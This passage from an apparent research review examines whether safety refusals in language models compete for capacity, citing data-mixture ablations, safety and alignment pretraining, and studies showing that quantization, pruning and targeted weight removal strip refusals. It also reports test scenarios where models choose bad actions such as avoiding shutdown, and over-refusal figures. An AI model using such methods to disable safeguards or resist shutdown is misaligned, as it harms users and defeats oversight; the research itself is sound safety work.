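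Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions and then to use software tools. At a high learning rate, the second stage erased much of the chemistry, but at a lower one the model kept it. Guo and colleagues trained the same model on facts from news articles, which raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4, and then on 100 Alpaca examples, which lowered it to 37.9. The model lost about a fifth of what it had just learned, far less than the safety it lost in the same kind of training. A skill learned late in training can therefore be as fragile as refusal or much more durable, but nobody has yet compared the two at several learning rates in the same model.

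## Experiments that vary the share and timing of safety data

The experiments described so far mostly changed what a model learned last. A data-mixture ablation trains the same model several times on the same amount of data, changing only the share of safety examples or when they appear in training. Every version has the same number of parameters, so if one keeps its safety behaviors and another loses them, a shortage of parameters can't be the whole explanation.

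A drop in capability is harder to interpret, because with a fixed token budget each added safety example replaces other data. Suppose the budget is 100 million tokens and a quarter of them concern safety. Raising that share to half cuts the other data from 75 million tokens to 50 million. If capability then falls, the cause may be the loss of a third of the capability data rather than a lack of parameter capacity.

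### Raising the share of unsafe prompts

*Safety Mid-Training* varies the share directly. The model was Qwen3-4B, fresh from pretraining, and the training data paired each prompt with worked reasoning and an answer. With short reference documents included, the full training set comes to about 200 million tokens. Some prompts were ordinary tasks, such as mathematics problems. Others were unsafe requests, for which the answer was a refusal or a safe alternative. The researchers kept the total amount of data fixed, changed the share of unsafe prompts and tested each model without further fine-tuning:

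| Unsafe share of prompts | ASR | Over-refusal | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.6 | 1.1 | 80.2 |
| 25% | 8.5 | 9.7 | 81.6 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 19.4 | 79.9 |
| 75% | 4.7 | 34.9 | 79.8 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 88.0 | 45.0 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over three sets of harmful requests. Capability is the average score on grade-school mathematics, MMLU and a test of following instructions.

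The first quarter cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 47 to 8.5 percent, which was most of the total reduction, and gave the best overall balance. With no unsafe prompts, the model ended slightly less safe than it began, as its ASR rose from about 42 to 47 percent.

From the first row to the fourth, the amount of capability data fell by three quarters, but the model's capability score fell by less than half a point. If refusals and ordinary skills had been competing for capacity, the score should have fallen more as the share of unsafe prompts grew. Over-refusal, however, rose at every step. The extra safety data changed which requests the model refuses but had little effect on most of its skills.

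Training on unsafe prompts alone, shown in the last row, mostly failed to bring the capability gains that the other mixtures brought. It did not cause a large overall loss, because the untrained model averaged only 48 percent on the same three tests. The mathematics score rose from 53 to 72 percent, while MMLU fell from 54 to 36. Part of the MMLU drop could come from refusals rather than lost knowledge, because a model that refuses 88 percent of harmless requests that merely look risky may also refuse some exam questions. This tendency to refuse also explains the perfect ASR.

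### Adding general data to refusal training

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a Portuguese model with 1.72 billion parameters, pretrained on about 42 billion tokens. An early round of safety training used 1,539 refusals and only 200 general examples, and the resulting model refused half of the harmless requests in a small test.

A controlled scan then varied the share of general data across six training runs. Each run used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping with harmless requests, plus enough general data to make up 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 percent of the mixture. The test had 16 harmful requests and 34 harmless ones. The model refused all 16 harmful requests when general data made up 30 percent or less of the mixture, then 15, 14 and 15 of them at 40, 50 and 60 percent. It refused 11 harmless requests at 10 percent, 3 at 40 percent, 2 at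 50 percent and 4 at 60 percent.

The fall from 11 wrongly refused requests to 2 is probably real. The other differences are one or two requests, and each point comes from a single training run. Menezes and colleagues treat the rise at 60 percent as possible noise. They recommend a share of 40 percent, but 15 refusals out of 16 are consistent with a true rate from about 72 to 99 percent.

The scan also increased the total number of examples, from about 2,000 to about 4,500, because it kept the number of refusals fixed. This makes the result slightly more informative about capacity, since the model was trained on more than 2,500 additional examples without clearly losing its refusals. But that is very few examples for a model of this size, so the test does little to strain its capacity.

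Changing the kind of examples also reduced refusals of harmless requests. An earlier version with about 49 percent general data still refused 8 of the 34 harmless requests, including some from people trying to help a friend in crisis. Menezes and colleagues added more examples of how to answer such requests, and the count fell to 4. On a larger test, the final model refused 97.2 percent of 218 harmful requests and 9.2 percent of 184 harmless ones.

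Safety training had little measurable effect on the model's other abilities. Its average classification score went from 45.0 to 45.1, and its scores on three Brazilian exams changed by at most 1.4 points, though these were close to guessing before training and had little room to fall. But the model followed strict formatting instructions on fewer prompts, dropping from 27.8 to 22.2 percent.

### Safety data from the start of pretraining

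Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, moved safety data to the beginning of training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 600 billion tokens. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite many of the harmful ones to explain the dangers. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which someone refuses a request, or lessons about why the request is wrong. They also inserted a warning tag throughout the remaining unsafe text. When the model generates an answer, a search method uses the tag to steer away from continuations that the model would tag as unsafe.

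A standard model of the same size went through ordinary pretraining. Both models then had the same kind of instruction tuning, including refusals, and both handled harmful requests well. After Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the standard model's attack success rate nearly quadrupled to 38.8 percent, while the safety-pretrained model's rate barely rose. The paper describes all the models' rates as close to zero before this step, but a nearly fourfold rise to 38.8 percent implies a starting point of about 10 percent.

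Maini and colleagues also added the measures one at a time and measured the ASR after the same mathematics training:

| Pretraining data | ASR after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8 |
| Safest text plus rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| The above plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The above plus moral lessons | 20.0 |
| The above plus warning tags | about 8 |

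All of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, so the range from 44 to 8 percent comes from the data and, in the last row, the search method. A model of this size therefore has enough capacity to learn refusals that survive this fine-tuning. The second row also fits poorly with the capacity-pressure hypothesis, because removing harmful text gave the model less to learn but made its safety more fragile. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it.

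The tags were much less effective when Maini and colleagues introduced them only during instruction tuning. The attack success rate after mathematics training was then about 30 percent instead of about 8 percent.

On nine standard benchmarks, the safety-pretrained model scored about as well as the standard one, and it did not refuse more often in a test of 300 harmless but sensitive requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favorable results for the released model, which answered 88.7 percent of ordinary instructions helpfully, compared with 93.7 percent for the paper's own standard model. The released model also met strict formatting requirements about half as often, and in one case it declined to write an advertisement for diapers because the product was for children. The two models were fine-tuned on different data, so pretraining may not explain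 the whole gap.

### The same safety habit, learned early or late

Li and colleagues designed an experiment to separate early from late safety training. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. In some versions of the text, a label of "safe" or "unsafe" followed every passage of up to about 100 words, and the text ended after an "unsafe" label. A model trained this way learns to check what it has just written and to stop if it is harmful.

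They tried the verdicts in pretraining, in fine-tuning, in both or in neither. One test supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The models complied with the following share of requests:

- No verdicts: 64.2 percent
- Verdicts in pretraining only: 65.5 percent
- Verdicts in fine-tuning only: 17.7 percent
- Verdicts in both: 7.5 percent

Including verdicts only in pretraining had no effect, because the later fine-tuning data had none and the model stopped writing them. Including them only in fine-tuning produced about four fifths of the total improvement. Adding them in pretraining as well cut the remaining failures by more than half. One reason is that the model got better at recognizing harmful answers. It caught 91 percent of them, compared with 80 percent when it learned to write verdicts only in fine-tuning, although it also raised slightly more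 false alarms.

The average score on six tests of knowledge and common sense fell slightly, from 47.6 to 46.8 percent, and instruction following improved a little.

After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, the ASR stayed close to zero for both the version with early verdicts and the version that had learned them only in fine-tuning. Early learning made a clear difference only under harmful fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also helped both versions by mixing about 30 of the original fine-tuning examples into the new data and, at test time, starting each answer with the marker that opens a verdict. Without either aid, the ASR of the model with early verdicts rose to 20.8 percent after the mathematics training and to 79.5 percent after harmful training.

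This failure suggests that a shortage of safety data is not the only reason safety is fragile. Verdicts appeared throughout 100 billion tokens of pretraining, yet a small set of mathematics problems still weakened the model's habit of giving them. The problems contained no verdicts, so the model probably learned to leave them out.

### Alignment documents at different stages

*Alignment Pretraining* tests a different behavior in larger models, which have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. For one model, about 1 percent of the data consisted of invented articles, stories and other documents in which an AI system behaves well in a high-stakes situation. In the test, the model reads about such a situation and chooses between a good action and a bad one, such as avoiding a shutdown.

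The standard model chose the bad action in 45 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on the invented documents. On questions about topics the invented documents were not written to cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. Removing most text about AI from the training data helped less, lowering the rate on those same questions to 22 percent.

The effect lasted through about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning and a round of preference training. Only about 7 percent of the fine-tuning conversations concerned safety, mostly misuse and toxic content rather than the kinds of choices in the test. Afterwards, when a prompt asked for good behavior, the model trained on the invented documents chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the standard model. The good behavior survived further harmless training, but the documents did not prevent a known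 side effect of narrow harmful training, in which a model starts behaving badly in general.

The invented documents worked nearly as well when they were added only at the end of training. One version of the model saw about 5.5 billion tokens of them spread over the whole of training, while another saw only 500 million, in a short extra stage at the end. After the same fine-tuning and preference training, the first chose the bad action 13.2 percent of the time and the second 15.2 percent. Eleven times as much data lowered the rate by only 2 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the theory of elasticity, where damage is simply inversely related to dataset size.

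The standard model averaged 49 percent across seven capability benchmarks, compared with 45 percent for the model trained with the documents throughout and 47 percent for the model trained with them added late. Most of the 4-point loss came from two tests, covering science questions and physical common sense, on which scores fell by 11 points each. Training each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so each condition had only one run, and some of these differences may be due to chance. The safety test is also limited, because choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

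### Mid-training compared with fine-tuning

The timing of safety data can matter even between two late training stages. *Safety Mid-Training* compares using the same worked reasoning in mid-training and in fine-tuning for Qwen3-4B. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 22.8 percent when the reasoning was used in fine-tuning, the same as with an ordinary fine-tuning set. Using it in mid-training lowered the ASR to 7.5 percent and raised average capability from 68.9 to 74.7 percent.

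The fine-tuned version had learned something from the data. On a set of jailbreaks from the same source as some of the training prompts, its ASR was 3.3 percent, compared with 28.7 percent for the mid-trained version. But on jailbreaks that people had posted online, the fine-tuned version's ASR was 44.8 percent and the mid-trained version's was 9.7 percent. The model evidently had enough capacity for the examples in both cases, and the two versions differed in how well their training generalized to unfamiliar requests. The stages may differ in more than timing, however. For example, the mid-training loss counted every token, including those in the prompt.

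The mid-trained model also kept its safety better under reinforcement learning. The researchers compared training on a mixture of safety and general prompts with training on 5,000 general prompts and no reward for safety. Dropping the safety prompts lowered the final safety score by 1.4 points in the mid-trained model and by 13.2 points in a model without mid-training.

### Three possible causes of a trade-off

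When more safety data makes a model less capable or less helpful, there are at least three possible causes:

- **Competing examples.** Safety data has replaced data that taught something useful. The loss should appear in models of every size, and it should disappear if developers add safety examples without removing anything.
- **Conflicting targets.** Similar requests call for opposite responses, and the examples don't show clearly where the line is. The model should refuse too much, and better examples of borderline requests should help.
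- **Lack of room.** The model can't hold both behaviors. Small models should lose the most, even when the amount of capability data stays the same.

Li and colleagues built an artificial setting in which missing data clearly caused the trade-off. They invented drugs and their effects, and trained models with 135 million parameters to answer medical questions but refuse to name a drug that would cause a harmful effect. Removing every text that mentioned a harmful effect made the models very safe, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73 to 54 percent. When Li and colleagues kept the texts about side effects and added verdicts, accuracy was 75 percent and the ASR after harmless fine-tuning was 2.2 percent. The small model therefore had enough capacity for both safety and accuracy, and the first version was less accurate because it had never seen some of the facts.

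In the two experiments that varied the share of safety data, over-refusal seems to come from conflicting training targets more than from limited capacity. It rose with the share of unsafe prompts while capability held steady, and Menezes and colleagues reduced it by using better examples, without adding parameters.

An experiment at a single model size can't rule out a capacity limit, because the limit might matter only in smaller models or at other data mixtures. Gu and colleagues found this kind of dependence for random facts, where the share of the training mixture needed for learning fell as models grew. Testing for it in safety behaviors requires training models of several sizes on each of several mixtures.

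*Safety Mid-Training* includes a small grid of this kind. It covers Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples of which none, half or all concerned safety. Some of the models had first trained on data from *Safety Pretraining* or *Alignment Pretraining*. The table shows how many points higher the ASR was when the fine-tuning data had no safety examples than when half of it did:

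| Training before fine-tuning | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining only | 9.1 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| With *Safety Pretraining* data | 24.7 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| With *Alignment Pretraining* data | 15.7 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| With safety mid-training | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The smallest model depended most on safety examples in every row, as the capacity-pressure hypothesis predicts. From 4 to 8 billion parameters there was no consistent trend, and the larger model did worse in two of the four rows. In the last row, the 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost as stable as the largest one when it had the right earlier training, so it must have had enough capacity for the behavior.

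The capability scores are even weaker evidence of a capacity shortage, which should have hurt the smallest model most. Raising the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data from zero to half never lowered scores by more than 1.3 points, and the largest drop was in an 8-billion-parameter model rather than the smallest one.

The grid has several weaknesses. Each model learned from reasoning written by a model of the same size, so the smaller ones probably had worse data. The results don't include over-refusal, which changed most in the share experiment. Ten thousand examples are also too few to fill the capacity of even the smallest model, so the grid is better evidence about fine-tuning than about competition during pretraining.

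The middle rows also conflict with the more optimistic results of the original papers. With 8 billion parameters and no safety examples in fine-tuning, the model with *Safety Pretraining* data had an ASR of 15.9 percent and the model with *Alignment Pretraining* data had an ASR of 18.0 percent, both worse than the 11.6 percent of a model with no early safety data. This isn't a replication of either paper, because the data came after pretraining instead of during it, the models learned from different fine-tuning answers, and the *Alignment Pretraining* documents weren't meant to teach refusal.

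Li and colleagues varied both the timing of the safety data and the size of the model, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Models with verdicts in both stages were the most robust at every size. Models that learned the verdicts only in fine-tuning became much better at recognizing harmful answers as model size increased, which narrowed the gap. Small models may lack the capacity to learn this from a limited set of examples, or larger models may learn more from each example.

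## Compression experiments: what is lost when a trained model loses precision or weights

Compression removes some of a model's capacity after training, whereas the data-mixture experiments kept the number of parameters fixed and changed what the model learned. Compression is the most direct test of the prediction that reducing capacity harms safety before capability.

### Rounding weights and removing them

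Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can label only 16 values, so a quantizer spaces 16 values evenly over the range of a group of weights and moves each weight to the nearest one:

rounded weight = s × round((w − z) / s) + z

Here w is the original weight, s is the step between values and z is the lowest value. If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the step with 4 bits is 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. With 8 bits there are 256 values about 0.006 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.235. A single weight of 3.0 in the group would widen the 4-bit step to about 0.25, so most methods round weights in small groups or rescale them first.

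Pruning sets weights to zero, usually the smallest ones, or removes whole neurons or layers. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts a model's storage by three quarters, while pruning 10 percent of the weights cuts it by about a tenth.

Some methods also round the activations, which are the numbers a model computes for each input. Activations hold nothing that the model learned, so rounding them adds error without reducing what the weights store. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits is therefore a cleaner test of capacity.

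Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 0.7 bits per parameter after rounding weights to 4 bits. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model could still hold 5.6 billion bits, about 56,000 times as much as 100,000 preference labels contain at one bit each.

### Safety and accuracy in the same model

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, compressed Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured both its attack success rate (ASR) and its average accuracy on 11 standard tasks. They also added random noise to the weights of the uncompressed model. The table includes the mildest noise they tried:

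| Version | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 10.7 | 67.8 |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0 | 65.3 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7 | 56.0 |
| 16 bits plus random noise | 14.7 | 64.9 |

With 4-bit weights, the model lost about 12 percent of its safe answers and less than 4 percent of its accuracy. If guessing gets about a third of the answers right on these tasks, the model's accuracy above guessing fell by about 7 percent. Safety fell further than accuracy by either measure, as the capacity-pressure hypothesis predicts.

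When the activations were rounded too, the loss of accuracy was no longer smaller than the loss of safety. The model lost 17 percent of its safe answers and about a third of its accuracy above guessing. Under two other ways of judging the answers, the attack success rate was 37 and 41 percent, which makes the loss of safe answers about equal to the loss of accuracy.

Adding random noise to the weights also weakened refusals, even though it doesn't reduce the number of bits, so some of the harm from quantization may come simply from changing the weights. But for a similar loss of accuracy, rounding raised the attack success rate by 10 points, compared with 4 for noise.

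### When text quality hides the loss

Developers often check a compressed model's general quality and take a good score as a sign that compression hasn't harmed its safety. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on six models with up to 7 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and format. The formats included GGUF, a family of 2- to 8-bit formats common on personal computers, and two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ.

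In nine combinations, text quality fell by no more than 2 points, or rose, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ:

| Model | Method | Change in text quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
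| Llama-3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The smallest model lost the most, which also fits the hypothesis. But the quality score in the table is BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text in meaning. A model can keep a good BERTScore while getting worse at mathematics, so the table doesn't show that the models kept their capabilities. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, AWQ and GPTQ damaged both text quality and refusals.

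The GGUF results are harder to explain by a shortage of capacity. As judged by a language model, no GGUF version with 4 or more bits changed any model's refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. The largest changes were 8 points at 3 bits and 16 at 2 bits. At 4 bits, AWQ changed refusal rates by up to 57 points and GPTQ by up to 51. The 4-bit GGUF format uses slightly more storage because it keeps some weights at higher precision, but that difference is small compared with the gap in refusal rates.

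Part of the gap may not come from rounding. Kadadekar ran the GGUF models in different software from the others, and an 8-point rise in text quality after compression suggests that something besides precision changed, such as how the prompts were formatted. The results also depend on how refusals are counted. For one model, the judge and a count based on typical refusal phrases differed by 65 points. However, a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, confirmed the classification of all nine cases.

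Kadadekar also examined the internal direction associated with refusal in the AWQ and GPTQ models. It had barely rotated in any of them, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97, even in models that had lost most of their refusals. This resembles Guo and colleagues' finding that, after fine-tuning, the signal for refusal remained but no longer determined the answer.

Medical models show a similar split. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) used GPTQ to quantize five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At 8 bits, medical exam scores barely changed. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost 17.8 percent of its refusals of harmful medical requests, while its score on a US licensing exam fell only from 59.6 to 58.9 percent.

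Other models in the study lost accuracy. Med42-8B, which is trained on medical data, fell from 61.0 to 56.9 percent on the same exam. BioMistral-7B lost a fifth of its score on an Indian entrance exam, but that loss means little because it had started at 21 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

### Refusals gained as well as lost

Quantization and pruning can be compared directly in Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*. They gave 100 harmful requests to six models, before and after compression, and counted how many answers changed between refusing and complying. They emphasize the refusals that disappeared, but subtracting those from all the changes gives the number of new refusals. Each cell shows refusals lost, then refusals gained:

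| Model | 4-bit weights | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |

When quantized to 4 bits, the six models together lost 34 refusals and gained 46. With 10 percent of the weights pruned, they lost 28 and gained 35, and with 20 percent pruned, they lost 44 and gained 40. Compression therefore changed which requests the models refused but hardly changed how many. The lost refusals are still a problem because an attacker needs only one of the requests that now work.

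Removing less storage can also cause greater losses. Pruning a fifth of the weights eliminated more refusals than 4-bit rounding, which discards three quarters of the bits.

Within the Llama family, the larger model changed fewer answers at 4 bits. The 8-billion-parameter model changed 6, and the 1-billion-parameter model changed 21. But this pattern did not hold across families, since Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, changed only 5, and Mistral, with 7 billion, changed 18.

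These counts are rough because the detector treated any answer containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so a harmful answer with a warning attached would be counted as safe. The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether safety or capability fell first.

Some forms of compression clearly raise the refusal rate. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing weights associated with unsafe behavior increased refusals on one set of harmful requests from 55.7 to 93.2 percent. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantization preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

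### When capabilities break first

Removing whole layers provides the clearest counterexample to the hypothesis. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Their safety score averages the share of 100 unsafe requests that a model refuses and the share of 100 harmless requests that it answers. A model that refuses every request, or none, scores 50 percent.

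Every model kept at most 7 percent of its original scores in mathematics and function calling (writing correct commands for other software). After correction for chance, the models kept 29 to 64 percent of their safety scores. Of the six abilities tested, only instruction following was less damaged than safety on average.

Removing less of the model produced the same ranking of losses. With one of its 16 layers removed, Llama-3.2 1B kept only 35 percent of its mathematics score but at least 75 percent of every other score, including safety.

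These small models lost capabilities first, even though they should have the least spare capacity. This is probably because solving a mathematics problem takes many steps and one mistake spoils the answer, whereas the first few words of a response often determine whether the model refuses. What a compressed model loses first may depend mostly on how much error each task tolerates.

Another experiment leaves the model's learned weights unchanged. While a model writes, it keeps intermediate results for the text so far in a temporary store called the KV cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports the effects of rounding only this cache. A Qwen model's refusals began to collapse at 6 bits, and about 90 percent of them flipped at 4 bits. Mistral-7B's refusals began to fail at 4 bits, while those of Llama and Gemma models held until 2 bits.

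The weights were unchanged, so lost storage can't explain these failures. The damage also extended beyond safety. At 6 bits, the Qwen model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.5 to 16.8 percent.

### Why the usual objective ignores refusals

Modern quantizers don't simply round each weight to the nearest value. They look for settings that keep each layer's output close to the original on a small set of sample texts. If W is a layer's weights, X its input and Q the rounding, they minimize the reconstruction error:

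‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that this objective gives no signal about safety. The sample texts are often passages from Wikipedia, which contain no requests for the model to refuse. The error also treats every deviation alike, whether it replaces a word with a synonym or turns a refusal into an answer.

Suppose two settings use the same number of bits, but one has an error of 0.40 and breaks a tenth of the refusals, while the other has an error of 0.41 and breaks none. The quantizer will select the first setting because its error is lower.

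Wee and colleagues compared four objectives on Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights and activations. Minimizing squared error reproduced the original outputs most closely but gave the lowest safety score.

### Adding a signal about safety

Their alternative, the contrastive alignment loss, uses two reference models: the aligned model and the pretrained model it came from.

loss = D(aligned, quantized) − 0.75 × D(pretrained, quantized)

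D measures how far the quantized model's token probabilities are from those of a reference model. Minimizing the loss moves the quantized model toward the aligned model and away from the pretrained one. The term that moves it away from the pretrained model covers only the 500 tokens, out of about 128,000 in the vocabulary, on which the two reference models differ most. The method needs no safety examples because the difference between the reference models shows what training after pretraining changed.

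The results for Llama-3.1-8B, again with 4-bit weights and activations, were:

| Version | Safety | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before quantization | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| Plain rounding | 37.5 | 34.9 |
| Best standard method | 57.5 | 65.3 |
| Contrastive alignment loss | 60.1 | 65.5 |

The last three versions use the same bit width, yet their safety scores range from 37.5 to 60.1. Most of that gain comes from better quantization in general, which also recovered accuracy. Adding the contrastive loss then recovered about half of the remaining drop in safety without lowering accuracy.

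The benefit was smaller for other models. Llama-2-7B recovered 0.8 of the 1.1 points it had lost, and Qwen2-7B recovered only 0.3 of 2.9. Both also lost some accuracy. The result is also sensitive to the settings. Changing the 0.75 in the formula to 0.5 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score from 60.1 to 58.1, close to the standard method's 57.5.

The safety test consists of multiple-choice questions, so a model could do well on it and still comply with harmful requests. Wee and colleagues did find better resistance to such requests in Qwen2-7B, the only model for which they plot it.

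*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair damage from earlier fine-tuning. A simple classifier trained on each layer of the aligned model separates harmless requests from harmful ones. During quantization, the method keeps the activations for harmless requests close to their original values and pushes those for harmful requests further onto the harmful side of the classifier's boundary. The classifiers used 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts, and quantization used 50 harmless and 150 harmful ones.

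They tested it on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model fine-tuned on data that was 10 percent harmful:

| Weights / activations | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before Q-realign | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| 8 bits / 8 bits | 8.7 | 47.8 |
| 4 bits / 16 bits | 13.6 | 45.4 |
| 4 bits / 4 bits | 2.9 | 28.4 |

When its weights took up a quarter of the storage, the model gave less than a third as many harmful answers as before. In the last row, the model had become incoherent and was close to guessing on the exam, so that result is not a success. Tan and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal, which could increase under a method that pushes harmful requests away from harmless ones.

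Additional training before quantization also helps. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 more steps of safety training and then quantized its weights to 4 bits. Its attack success rate was 9.0 percent, lower than the original model's 10.7 percent at 16 bits. They then added a short training stage that favored changes that kept the loss low across slightly shifted copies of the weights. This reduced the attack success rate after 4-bit quantization to 6.7 percent, as one would expect if refusals had been in a steep part of the loss landscape.

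Refusal also depends on which weights are pruned. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports refusal rates up to 50 percent higher, for the same amount of compute, when pruning spares the parts of the model that support refusal.

In all these cases, the usual method left the model less safe than it could have been at the same compressed size, so the number of bits was not what limited safety. The extra safety training did reduce capability somewhat. At 4 bits, the retrained model's accuracy was 62.7 percent, compared with 65.3 percent without that training.

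### Removing room without a second choice

In Gu and colleagues' knapsack theory, training allocates a model's limited capacity among the things it could store. Compression instead disturbs or deletes weights after training has arranged them for the full-size model, and the compressed model can't move a refusal from a damaged weight to a spare one. Losing a behavior this way shows that the way the weights stored it was sensitive to the disturbance, but not that the smaller model lacks room for it. Small models trained from scratch test the effects of limited capacity better, because training can arrange everything to fit from the start.

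A short round of retraining can restore much of the ability a model loses in compression. After Dhoka and colleagues removed 2 of the 16 layers from Llama-3.2 1B, it kept on average about 35 percent of its original scores across the six abilities. They then retrained the 14-layer model on 1 million tokens, divided equally among structured output, function calling, instruction following, mathematics, safety and general instructions, and the average rose to 83 percent.

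## Studies of where safety sits in the weights

Compression changes weights throughout a model, so it can't show which weights refusals depend on. Other researchers have searched for those weights directly. Fine-tuning can compete with safety for capacity only if both use the same weights. Even then, shared weights would not prove that the model lacks capacity, because refusing a request and answering one may need much of the same processing.

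### A small region in Llama 2

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored each weight in two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They gave one score for the weight's effect on refusals of harmful requests and another for its effect on answers to ordinary instructions, which they call utility. They then selected the weights that scored high for refusals but not for utility.

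The remaining weights made up about 3 percent of the model. Removing them raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0 to over 90 percent, while average accuracy on six standard tasks fell from 58 percent but stayed above 50 percent. Wei and colleagues also examined ranks, the independent directions in a weight matrix's output, and found that fewer than 100 of 4,096, or about 2.5 percent, carried safety separately from utility.

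A fall in accuracy from 58 to 50 percent removes about two fifths of the margin above guessing, which would earn about 37.5 percent on these tasks. In one of the rank experiments, however, the ASR reached 71 percent with no loss of accuracy, so some of what refusal depends on is separate from what these tasks require.

When Wei and colleagues removed the top-scoring safety weights without setting aside the utility weights, accuracy fell to about 35 percent, no better than guessing. Removing only the top-scoring rank lowered it to 38 percent. The weights that matter most for refusals are therefore also needed for almost everything else the model does, and the 3 percent includes only the weights that refusals use and other abilities don't.

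Wei and colleagues suggest that the small size of this region may explain why fine-tuning damages safety so easily. But freezing safety-critical weights during fine-tuning gave little protection, so overwriting them can't be the only way fine-tuning damages safety.

### The same neurons for safety and helpfulness

A neuron is a unit inside a layer that outputs a single number, called its activation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B for safety and recorded which neurons' activations changed most. They then copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, about 3 to 6 percent of the total, into a version of each model without the safety training. This recovered over 90 percent of the trained model's safety, while copying the activations of random neurons had no effect. Five training runs with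 different random seeds produced almost the same list of neurons.

The copied activations also depend on what the safety-trained model computed in earlier layers, so producing the behavior may take many more neurons than the 20,000 that are enough to transfer it.

The training method also suggests that safety needs little room in the weights. It made the model behave more safely by turning existing neurons up or down, adjusting only one scaling factor per neuron. Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 of these factors, equal to about 0.005 percent of its number of weights.

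Chen and colleagues also trained separate copies of each model to be more helpful and found the neurons that changed most. About 15,000 neurons were on both the safety list and the helpfulness list, while two random lists of 20,000 would have only about 1,100 in common. When the researchers copied the helpful model's activations for the shared neurons into the safe model, it became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect, and both results held in all three models. They conclude that the two goals conflict because they need different activations from the same neurons.

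A shortage of neurons probably doesn't explain why training for safety and training for helpfulness changed mostly the same neurons. The safe and helpful models were separate, so the two behaviors weren't competing for neurons, and each model had more than 300,000 others available.

Neurons for other goals, such as reasoning, had much less in common with the safety neurons. This can be consistent with Yan and colleagues' finding that switching off refusal neurons also harms mathematics, because the two studies measured different things. A neuron can be necessary for mathematics even if training for better reasoning hardly changes it.

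### Do different datasets lead to the same weights?

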